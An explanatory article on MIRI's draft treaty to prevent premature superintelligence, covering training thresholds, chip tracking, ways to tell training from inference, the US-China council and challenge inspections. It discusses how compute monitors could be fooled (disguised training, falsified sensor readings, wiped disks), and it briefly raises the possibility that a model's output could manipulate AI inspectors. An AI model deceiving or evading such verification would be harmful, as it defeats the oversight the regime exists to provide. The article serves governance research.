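# Verification, enforcement and institutions in MIRI's draft superintelligence treaty

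## What the draft would halt, and who would run it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Many AI companies say they aim to build it. In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty that would stop them, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. States that joined, which the draft calls Parties, would limit the size of AI training runs, put large groups of AI chips under monitoring and ban some kinds of AI research, for decades if necessary.

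The draft is an example that no government has adopted, and its authors write that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. They present it as a long-term goal and sketch six stages, starting with a joint US-Chinese declaration on responsible AI and reaching the full agreement only at the fourth. A shorter version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference (IASEAI). It includes the case for the agreement but omits the appendices, one of which contains the articles.

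That case starts from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. The proposal does not depend on full agreement with them. The authors note that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. Their main technical worry is alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. A modern AI's behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters set by an automated process rather than written by engineers. Nobody can reliably tell from these numbers why a system made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation.

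No one can say beforehand how large a training run would have to be to produce something dangerous. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the proposal, compared the position to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The draft therefore favours stopping early. This is also more practical, because inspectors need only police the making of new models as long as no existing one is dangerous. Once someone has built a model that could cause a catastrophe, or automate much of AI research, inspectors would have to police its use as well, which the drafters expect to be more invasive. In November 2025 they judged the draft technically sufficient if states implemented it "today", but warned that progress could weaken it. The conference version repeats that judgement word for word eight months later, although progress in the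 meantime could have made it untrue.

The authors estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China halted too, but without enforcement elsewhere, the halt might last a couple of years. The draft is therefore meant to cover every country, with the United States and China in charge.

### Training, chips and thresholds

Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The draft mostly does not restrict inference on existing models. It limits training by size, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

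The draft would let anyone train a model without approval using less than 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold. Runs between that figure and 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, would need approval and oversight, and larger runs would be banned. Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, which would cover any training of a model that predates the agreement. The draft includes this limit because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Nobody can recall those copies, but states can try to stop people from improving them much.

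These are low limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would forbid a repeat of it. MIRI set the limit below the frontier because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. It cites an estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year. If that continued for two years, a training run at the Strict Threshold would match one that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, which is three times what DeepSeek-V3 used. The research bans are meant to slow this progress, but they may not stop it. Someone would then have to lower the limits, so it matters a good deal who has the power to do that.

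The draft measures hardware against the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that performs 990 trillion operations a second in a standard number format. A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, whether the chips are in one place or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own a cluster by accident. Running at full rated speed, 16 H100s would reach the Monitored Threshold in about a week and the Strict Threshold in about two years. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the Strict Threshold in under three hours. States must therefore declare covered clusters and open them to monitoring, while smaller sets of chips may stay where they are.

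For legal purposes, the draft defines ASI as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is narrower than the everyday sense. No inspector could test for that, so Article II presumes that unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build ASI, whatever its makers intended.

### The arms control agreements behind it

Most of the draft's procedures have a model in an existing agreement. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970 and now with 191 parties, bars states with nuclear weapons from passing them on and other parties from acquiring them, but lets all parties use peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites to check that states keep such commitments, and monitors more than 700 declared facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention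 (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons among its 193 parties and has its own inspection agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

The US-Soviet missile treaties worked without an agency of this kind, with each side inspecting the other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned most of the two powers' missiles with ranges between battlefield and intercontinental. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 capped each side at 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads.

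Scher and colleagues write that these precedents show what states can do, but not whether it will work for AI. Scher's reasons for doubt are that private companies build AI, whereas governments own the world's nuclear weapons, and that far more money is at stake than in most earlier bans. The market for the chemicals that the 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out to protect the ozone layer was around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth some $4 trillion in August 2025. Unlike a nuclear arsenal, which gives its owner an advantage over rivals, a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. This difference favours an agreement, but only if governments believe it exists.

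### Two governments and a technical body

Article III gives the coalition of Parties two bodies. The Executive Council governs, and at the start its only members are the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the head of the technical staff and approves short-notice inspections of suspected sites. Every decision to act requires consensus, so either country can block a change. The Council may invite other Parties to join a debate and show them sensitive information for that purpose, but they have no vote.

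The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) is the expert staff. It receives states' declarations about chips and training runs, coordinates the monitoring and proposes technical rules. Its divisions deal with:

- chip tracking and manufacturing
- chip use
- research controls
- the consolidation of information from states and informants
- technical reviews
- administration and finance
- legal and compliance matters

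A Director-General runs the CTB for a four-year term, renewable once, and can create or close divisions.

The CTB can revise technical definitions and thresholds, subject to a veto by either government. Where inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that states must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

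Suppose a new technique allowed a run of 10^23 FLOP to achieve what used to take 10^24. The Director-General could immediately cut the Strict Threshold tenfold, but the old figure would return after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep the new one. A government whose own companies stood to gain from the technique could therefore let the cut lapse by withholding its agreement. Article III does not settle whether the Director-General could then issue the same order again. It also gives each Council member a general veto over CTB decisions, but does not make clear whether a member could use it before the thirty days had passed.

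The consensus rule prevents short-term pressure on one government from loosening the limits, which MIRI counts as a strength, but it also lets one government block the tightening that better algorithms would require. The same rule covers the budget and the appointment of a Director-General, and Article III has no fallback for a year in which the two governments fail to agree on either. The regular budget comes from assessed contributions by Council members, so at first the United States and China would pay all of it, and a dispute between them could leave the staff without money.

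Article XIII allows the CTB to test models that come out of declared training runs, at its own facilities or in monitored clusters. The results can help show whether a threshold has become too generous, and the CTB can use them when it reconsiders the limits. Parties may receive a summary. The Director-General can release details to them or to the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. According to the commentary, the CTB should also watch for new ways of getting more out of old models, for example by better prompting. But the article covers only models created through declared training, which leaves out those that already existed when the agreement took effect, including the most capable in the world at that time. The CTB could test the downloadable ones on its own initiative, but Article XIII gives it no power to demand access to the rest.

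Article XIV governs amendments to the articles themselves. The Council circulates a proposal to all Parties with its reasons, and the amendment takes effect when the Council reaches consensus. Other Parties don't vote, but they may send recommendations, which the Council must consider and may reject. The Council also invites all Parties to a review conference every three years. The commentary describes a high bar for amendments, with "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires the support of only the two Parties on the Council.

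### From an agency of all Parties to a council of two

Two months earlier, in September 2025, others at MIRI had published a draft with quite different institutions on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has nearly the same training limits and the same 16-chip threshold, but it would have created an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all Parties, an elected council and a technical secretariat. The conference would have set policy, overseen the budget and chosen most of the council. All Parties would have funded the agency, on a scale derived from the United Nations' own.

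| | September 2025 version | November 2025 draft | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | Two members at first, the United States and China | 35 members |
| Most decisions | Majority, one vote each | Consensus, with a veto for each member | Majority, one vote each; two-thirds for the budget |
| Meeting of all members | Conference at least once a year | Review conference every three years | General Conference every year |
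| Amendment | Any Party can block | The council alone decides | Two-thirds of members must accept |

The November commentary says that the Executive Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the IAEA, which is more than a decade older than the NPT. The Council also bears little resemblance to the IAEA's board, which has 35 members (IAEA, 2025). Under the IAEA Statute, each member has one vote and a simple majority decides most questions, so no single government can veto them. The board also answers to a General Conference of all the agency's members, and the Statute bases the agency on their "sovereign equality". In June 2026, The Times of Israel (2026) reported that the board had passed a resolution demanding that Iran report its uranium stocks and give inspectors access to its facilities, which Iran's envoy denounced. The draft's Council could not pass such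 a resolution about the United States or China without that country's agreement.

The September council is much closer to the IAEA model. The November one looks more like the missile treaties cited in the same passage, in which two rivals check on each other. The likeness is partial, because the INF Treaty and START I mainly bound the two powers that ran them, while this agreement would have two powers run a regime that binds every member.

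One stated reason for changing the September approval rules is that the agreement can respond to events faster if fewer states have to approve a revision. This holds for amendments. The IAEA was still appealing in 2024 for enough members to accept a change to its Statute's article on the board, and the September rule, which let a single Party block an amendment, would have been even slower. The argument is weak for technical rules. In the September version, a majority settled a proposed change if the council could not reach consensus within 24 hours. No state had a veto under that rule, whereas two states have one in the November draft.

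The new rule ensures that other countries can never outvote the United States or China. Plausibly, neither would join without that guarantee. The authors say that the arrangement reflects where power over AI lies, and they expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips and to trust only its own analysts. So the November draft has the two countries run separate verification efforts, built on their intelligence services, instead of relying on an international agency as the sole inspector. It also requires the CTB to pass them everything it learns.

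MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) presents the agreement as a defensive alliance of rivals against a common threat, like the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. It considers this a better analogy than nonproliferation, which keeps a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, while the agreement would keep ASI from everyone, including the superpowers. The essay acknowledges that the threat from AI may not seem clear, external or possible to defeat. Its examples also raise doubts about how long such an alliance could last. The longest of its seven coalitions, between Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan, lasted ten years by the essay's dating, and three others lasted about two. A halt might have to last for decades, without a threat as visible as an invading army to hold the partners together.

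Other states lose much of their influence in the redesign. In the September draft, Britain, France and Russia had guaranteed seats, and every other Party could be elected to one. All of them had a vote on policy and a say over amendments. In the November draft they can send recommendations, attend reviews and, according to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, place representatives in the CTB's research controls division. They would not have to contribute funding. But two foreign governments could add to their obligations, or decide when the halt should end, without asking them. A Party that objected could only withdraw, and it would have to give up its large chip clusters to do so.

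The authors acknowledge that strong states will join only if the agreement serves their interests, and they leave the Council's eventual membership to negotiation. Under the consensus rule, each new member would have a veto, so offering seats to win states' support would sacrifice the speed that justified keeping the Council small. The IAEA's history suggests that states would demand seats. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) recounts how states have argued over fair representation on the IAEA's board since before the agency existed. The board has grown from 23 members to 35.

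Taiwan poses a special difficulty because it produces most of the world's AI chips and Beijing does not recognise it as a state. Taiwan is also outside the NPT, but it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. MIRI cites this as a precedent and suggests that Taiwan make a similar declaration about AI and open its sites to routine and short-notice inspection. The comparison omits that China would hold half the votes on the body supervising those inspections, whereas the United States is the only other government in the nuclear arrangement. Article I also allows only Parties to own or operate AI chips and the factories that could contribute to ASI. If Taiwan stayed formally outside the treaty, as MIRI proposes, its chip plants would need an exemption that Article I does not contain.

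## Declaring and inspecting chips and training runs

Routine verification would start with a list of chips. Article V gives each Party 120 days after the agreement enters into force to find every covered cluster on its territory, bring it into a facility that the CTB knows about and submit a register. The register records the chips' location, type, quantity and any serial numbers, along with the equipment that links them. Parties must update it at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within their own borders, and wait for the CTB's approval. Inspectors may watch the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until the CTB certifies its destruction.

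Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft suggests that facilities be within 12 hours of an international airport so that inspectors can reach them. If a Party's chips are in too many places to monitor, the CTB can require the Party to consolidate them.

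START I began in much the same way. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons, and hundreds of inspections followed in the first few years. But a missile in its silo has the same purpose at every visit, whereas a data centre's operator can switch its chips to a prohibited use in an afternoon without moving any of them.

### Speed, size and the search for clusters

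Scher and colleagues assume that chips train with 8-bit numbers at half their peak rate, which for an H100 is about 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they need 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The same calculation gives the other times.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by (Appendix D) | Value of satellite images to other states |
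|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

A data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete about 77 training runs at the Strict Threshold between quarterly updates of the register. One with 100,000 could finish four in the 12 hours inspectors might need to arrive. Checking how chips are used therefore requires constant monitoring, although occasional visits can establish where they are.

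The 16-chip limit helps enforce the main training ban well, since a prohibited run on that many chips would take two years and few people would wait that long. It works less well for the ban on large post-training runs, which starts at 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which the agreement would leave unmonitored, could reach that threshold in 73 days. The commentary on the limit gives times only for 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but it notes that the limit may have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, which would double the 73 days to 146.

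Smaller clusters are harder to find. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A hundred thousand of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and the transmission lines needed to supply that are visible even in public satellite images. Sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies can probably find data centres down to around 10,000 H100s. Below 1,000, Appendix D relies on owners' reports, sales records, physical inspections and people with inside knowledge. Sales records are far from complete. MIRI estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

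The appendix also distinguishes methods a government can use to search its own territory from methods other states can use to check on it. For instance, police can pose as chip dealers to catch people assembling small clusters, but a foreign service that tried this would violate the country's sovereignty. Other states would therefore have fewer ways to find small clusters, and they would have to worry that a government might not want to find those on its own territory.

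The timetable in Appendix D conflicts with Article V. The appendix takes until the second year to register the smallest covered clusters, while the article allows 120 days for all of them. Under the appendix, owners should have reported every covered cluster by day 100, so the rest of the two years may be for finding unreported ones. But Article V obliges each Party to locate all its clusters within 120 days, whether or not their owners report them. On the appendix's timetable, many Parties would then be in breach for about twenty months. Most of the world's chips are in a few large data centres, which limits the harm. Still, a cluster of just under 100 H100s needs only about four months to reach the Strict Threshold, so it could complete six banned runs before the search for it was due to end.

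### Watching the factories

AI chips usually last only a few years, so in time the agreement would depend on tracking new ones. Article VI requires the CTB to track every AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared cluster. Where it cannot do this, production stops until it can. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. Unless negotiators finished it before the agreement took effect, AI chip production would have to stop on the first day.

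The advanced chip industry is unusually easy to monitor because so few companies supply it. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. MIRI acknowledges that China's own supply chain is a growing exception.

The Executive Council may also cap the world's annual output of AI chips at a level that replaces old ones and allows modest growth. The draft doesn't give a figure. The cap is meant to prevent breakout, in which a state stockpiles chips, leaves the agreement and builds ASI before others can stop it. Chip sales between Parties have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment need the Council's consensus, because a country could join, build a chip industry and withdraw.

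The precedent here is the INF Treaty, which for thirteen years allowed inspectors at the gates of certain former missile plants. They could weigh the vehicles that came out and x-ray some of them, but could not go inside. Checking at the gate was possible because a missile needs a large vehicle. A chip fits in a pocket, and its outside shows little of what it can do, so inspectors would have to follow production inside the plant. They might also want to know whether a chip matches its published design. On that question, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that no existing technique gives enough protection by itself, and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips.

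### Telling training from inference

Article VII requires continuous verification of what the chips in every declared cluster are doing. The CTB could use resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, or mechanisms inside the chips. It could also repeat a declared computation and compare the results. Checks at military and intelligence sites could be less intrusive. If the CTB cannot get enough assurance about a cluster, the owner must switch it off, so better verification would allow more of the world's AI hardware to keep running.

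The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites in a similar way, with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals. In some respects chips are easier to account for than uranium, because they can carry serial numbers and large numbers of them are hard to hide. But while an inventory can reveal that uranium has been diverted, it would not reveal three hours of forbidden training, which leaves every chip in place and produces a file that the owner can copy. Seals and cameras are good for showing that nobody has touched something, so they would suit chips that are switched off, but the agreement is supposed to let most chips keep working.

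START I is a closer parallel for monitoring machines in use. Each side gave the other almost all the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to interpret it. Chips could supply far more data than missiles, but that data would include trade secrets, private conversations and perhaps military plans. Most of the recent research is about how to learn enough from a chip without exposing this information.

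Connecting chips with slow cables could prevent training while still allowing inference, because training with the algorithms of 2025 requires much faster communication between chips than inference does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar restriction built into the chip, which would limit how many chips can be connected.

Another approach is to recognise training by its physical effects. During inference, a chip only runs data forward through the model. During training, it also works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the parameters. These steps leave a pattern in the chip's power draw. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Lisa Thiergart considered it unclear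 whether classifiers based on such patterns would work for agreements between states, since a government might accept training at half speed to hide it.

Experiments in 2026 give some reason for optimism. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They ran about 160 workloads on nine types of chip, and their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. They then invented 20 ways to disguise training and tested the classifier on each without having shown it that one before. It detected at least 90% of the training in 15 of them, but its accuracy fell as low as 43% on the hardest.

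About 3% of innocent runs set off a false alarm. If inspectors judged each chip separately in a data centre with 100,000 chips, they would wrongly suspect about 3,000 at a time. Combining readings from many chips should reduce false alarms, though the experiments never used more than eight chips at once. More fundamentally, the owner's software reads the sensors, so the results hold only if the owner cannot falsify the readings. Current chips are not secure enough to guarantee that a government couldn't do so.

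Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own sensor around a chip's power cables. Using five seconds of current measurements, they could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried disguising training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise against a classifier trained on the other three. For three of the disguises, at least 99% of the training was detected. Detection was lower for the fourth until they added a rule that raised it to at least 98%. They ran all the tests on a single Nvidia H200 chip. At a real site, the verifier would need physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence.

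Measuring a whole data centre's power draw from outside would be much less intrusive. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training keeps a site near full power for days or months, with sudden drops and recoveries within seconds, whereas the load from inference varies at random. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a method for detecting training from an entire site's power draw, but tests it on simulated measurements for lack of real ones.

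Inspectors can learn little from power readings about which model is running or why. In a MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a system that could give them this information. Devices on the network cables would compute a digital fingerprint of all the data passing in and out of a group of chips. The owner would keep the data, and the inspectors would receive only the fingerprints. The inspectors could later pick some fingerprints at random, and the owner would have to produce the matching data inside a sealed facility, where computers belonging to each side would repeat the calculation and compare results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) works out the network part of the system.

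The design doesn't require the two sides to trust the same chip. Cankaya has good reason to avoid this requirement, because nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have failed with anything beyond very simple circuits.

Random checks can be effective even when few records are false. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A run at the Strict Threshold would occupy a data centre of 100,000 H100s for 2.8 hours, or 0.13% of a 90-day period. If samples cover that period evenly, a thousand checks would have a 73% chance of catching the run, and three thousand would have a 98% chance. A banned post-training run can be a tenth of that size and would need ten times as many checks for the same chance of detection. The calculation assumes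 that the records are complete and that every check works. A mismatch might also come from a technical fault, so the two governments would need an agreed way to tell faults from violations before accusing each other.

No one has yet built the whole system. The draft relied on a 2024 estimate that secure mechanisms inside chips would take two to five years to develop, and MIRI knew of no significant progress since. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that the engineering company Amodo graded the parts of a system based on repeating computations. Amodo rated the algorithms as well advanced, but the security of the checking computers, the installation of network devices and physical security as behind schedule. Some steps are also slow. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, estimates that proving that one of Nvidia's GB200 machines holds no hidden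 data would take about 24 hours, or 43 minutes if inspectors ignored its disks.

Lucid describes its system as "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and plans an 18-month trial in which independent experts will try to defeat it. The trial will use 16 H100s, one fewer than the smallest cluster of H100s that the draft would cover. On this evidence, the CTB could not yet certify a large data centre with instruments alone. It would have to keep people on site, restrict the connections between chips or order the owner to switch the chips off.

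### Permission to train

Under Article IV, a developer's government would report a training run between the two thresholds to the CTB, and would submit all the code and training data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors representing the United States and China would check on site that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors would have to agree in writing before training could start, and either could demand changes. The CTB could ask for copies of the model during the run and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities.

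The article sets no deadline for the inspectors' answer and does not require them to give reasons. On 1,000 H100s, a run at the bottom of the range takes under three hours, far less than anyone would need to examine its training data, so waiting for the inspectors would probably take longer than the training. The CTB can exempt work that it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, and can even let such work exceed the Strict Threshold. Without generous exemptions, two governments would be involved in every medium-sized AI project in the world.

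That could be hard for other countries to accept. A French company, for example, would have to open its code and data to officials from two foreign powers, both of which have AI companies of their own. Inspectors may not take away data or storage devices, and the CTB must log access and guard against copying, but inspectors could still remember methods they had read about.

The draft cites the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for its thresholds. Seismographs in one country can estimate the size of an explosion in another, but no instrument can do the same for a training run, so Article IV needs on-site inspectors.

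### Old models and better algorithms

The draft leaves inference mostly unrestricted, on the premise that no existing model is dangerous to run. MIRI wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. By contrast, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the uses of AI at inference among the things a verification system might have to establish.

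As of December 2026, this premise is out of date. AI agents write most of the code at the leading companies and complete many of the research tasks that staff give them, although they are still poor at inventing new training methods. If a halt began now, these models could keep running on declared chips. Using them for banned research would violate the agreement, but inspectors could catch it only by examining what people asked the models to do. The draft's commentary warns that such monitoring might become impossible as models improve.

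AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, which shows that some monitoring of inference is feasible, though it is unclear how much they miss. Cankaya considers the forbidden use of an approved model the hardest violation to detect, and suggests that AI inspectors could read samples of a model's output inside the sealed facility. It is unclear whether these inspectors could resist manipulation. Cankaya also expects that measuring the size of training runs, or the share of computing that goes to training, will not be enough to stop covert development. This doubt is significant coming from MIRI, because Article IV of its draft treaty depends on the size of training runs.

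AI research also affects how long the 16-chip limit would remain useful. The draft assumes that the computing power needed for a given result falls threefold each year, a figure from a March 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. At that rate, about five H100s would be able to do after one year what takes 16 at the start, and one would be enough after two and a half years. According to Appendix D, registration is not expected ever to cover single chips.

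Threefold a year is a historical average, and progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in computing power, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Their estimate also predates the AI models that now help with research. If those models raised the rate to tenfold a year, one H100 could replace 16 in under fifteen months. Without effective research bans, threefold looks more like a minimum than a safe figure for planning, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues think this may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible.

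## Finding hidden projects and banned research

Registers and sensors cover only the chips that someone has declared. A government building ASI in secret would leave its chips off the register, and a researcher looking for a better training method might need too few chips to have to register them. To detect both, Articles VIII to X rely mainly on national intelligence services and on people willing to disclose what they know, and use short-notice inspections to check what these sources report.

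### Spies and informants

Article X calls for each Party to monitor the others with its own satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensing, known in arms control treaties as national technical means. Parties may not interfere with each other's systems or deliberately hide things from them. Scher and colleagues borrowed this language from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments can pass their findings to the CTB's Information Consolidation division. The article doesn't require anyone to spy or give the CTB an intelligence service, because Scher and colleagues think a threat to everyone's survival gives states enough reason to look.

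Satellites could count missile silos, but they would reveal much less about a secret AI project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. People who know about a project are therefore a more important source of evidence. Appendix D of the draft rates whistleblowers as very useful to foreign verifiers even for clusters of 16 H100s, which satellites cannot detect.

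The draft protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, together with their families and close associates. Parties must prevent anyone from dismissing, prosecuting or attacking them. Confidentiality contracts would not bind them, and Parties must offer them asylum and safe transit. The IAEA's system has no explicit protection of this kind. The precedents cited for asylum are two American laws. One from 1949 admitted up to a hundred defectors a year, and one from 1992 offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists.

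The draft does not offer informants money, because governments might see rewards as paying their citizens to betray them. Scher is more favourable to rewards and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010.

Article X does not fully protect a Chinese engineer who reports a secret Chinese data centre to the CTB. The CTB must protect informants' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary, but it must also give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. The engineer's report would therefore go to the Chinese government. Leaving out the engineer's name might not help if only a few dozen people knew the facts. The engineer would be safer going straight to the American government, which the article also permits.

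Intelligence services have a similar problem. An American agency that sent the CTB evidence of a hidden Chinese site would also be sending it to China, perhaps with clues to how the agency got it. MIRI suggests borrowing the rule that whoever supplies intelligence controls who else may see it. That rule is incompatible with a ban on withholding, so negotiators would have to drop one.

### Inspecting a suspected site

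Suppose one Party suspects another of keeping 2,000 undeclared H100s in a warehouse. At the speed the draft assumes, those chips could complete a training run at the Strict Threshold in about six days. The first Party takes its evidence to the Executive Council and requests a challenge inspection. The Council can ask for more information, approve the inspection or drop the matter, and Article X sets no deadline for its decision.

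If the Council approves, the host country must open the warehouse within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from a Party may watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it, which would make it hard to drive the chips away. However, the article does not mention data leaving by cable, so the operator could send a trained model elsewhere and start wiping the disks. Inspectors would still find 2,000 undeclared chips, a violation in itself, but they might not learn what the chips had been used for.

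The Party requesting an inspection and the Party hosting it must both accept the inspectors. The CTB keeps lists of approved people, which should prevent most last-minute arguments, but the draft has no rule for cases where the host rejects everyone proposed. The inspectors may tell the Council only what is relevant to the agreement.

A Party need not accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit. That is enough to follow up good tips but far too few to search for hidden sites without them. If a cluster of 100 H100s could be in any of 1,000 buildings, 20 random inspections would have a 2% chance of finding it. Appendix D suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters use about as much electricity as large data centres and could conceal one. If those visits counted towards the limit, a country with many smelters could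 use up its year's inspections on them.

### When the suspect has a veto

If the warehouse is in the United States or China, its government can block the inspection, because the Council must approve it by consensus. The 24-hour period doesn't start without that approval. These are also the two countries where companies do most frontier AI development.

The September 2025 version of the same article, *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, required only a majority of the council, or eight of 15 votes. It used the agency's own inspectors, although the host still had to approve them.

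Scher and colleagues say they modelled their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), but they reversed its central rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the convention's council stops it. *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, says that stopping an inspection requires three-quarters of all council members to decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or otherwise improper. The council's discussions cannot delay the inspectors.

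| | November 2025 draft | September 2025 version | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council vote | Consensus to approve | Majority to approve | Three-quarters of all members to stop it |
| If the council does nothing | No inspection | No inspection | Inspection goes ahead |
| Can the United States or China block an inspection of itself by its own vote? | Yes | No | No |
| Timing | Access within 24 hours of the council's call | Access within 24 hours of the agency's call | At least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country |

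No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the CWC's stronger rule remains untested. The OPCW, the convention's inspection agency, has instructions to stay ready for one and reports on its readiness, including in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The possibility of an inspection may deter cheating, but it did not deter Syria.

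Syria joined the CWC in 2013. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observers thought that Syria's declared chemical weapons programme was gone by 2016. The Assad government fell in December 2024, and its successors let inspectors look further. OPCW (2026) reported that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, of which inspectors had visited 20 since March 2025. In May 2026, AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that dozens of undeclared munitions had been found, including aerial bombs and rockets. No member state demanded a challenge inspection during the intervening years, though any of them could have. Even with a good voting rule, some government must be willing to make the accusation and risk inspectors finding nothing.

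The draft also cites the IAEA's request for a special inspection in North Korea, which followed intelligence about undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused the request in 1993 and announced that it would leave the NPT. The inspectors never got the access they wanted, but the refusal put North Korea visibly in breach of its obligations. A similar refusal by the United States or China would not breach the draft treaty, because a Council member has no duty to admit challenge inspectors until it has itself voted for the inspection.

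The two powers' independent verification would partly make up for this. Neither needs the other's permission to use satellites, intercept messages or recruit informants, and each receives everything the CTB collects. Together these sources would probably reveal a large secret data centre. An innocent government could invite inspectors in to end a false alarm.

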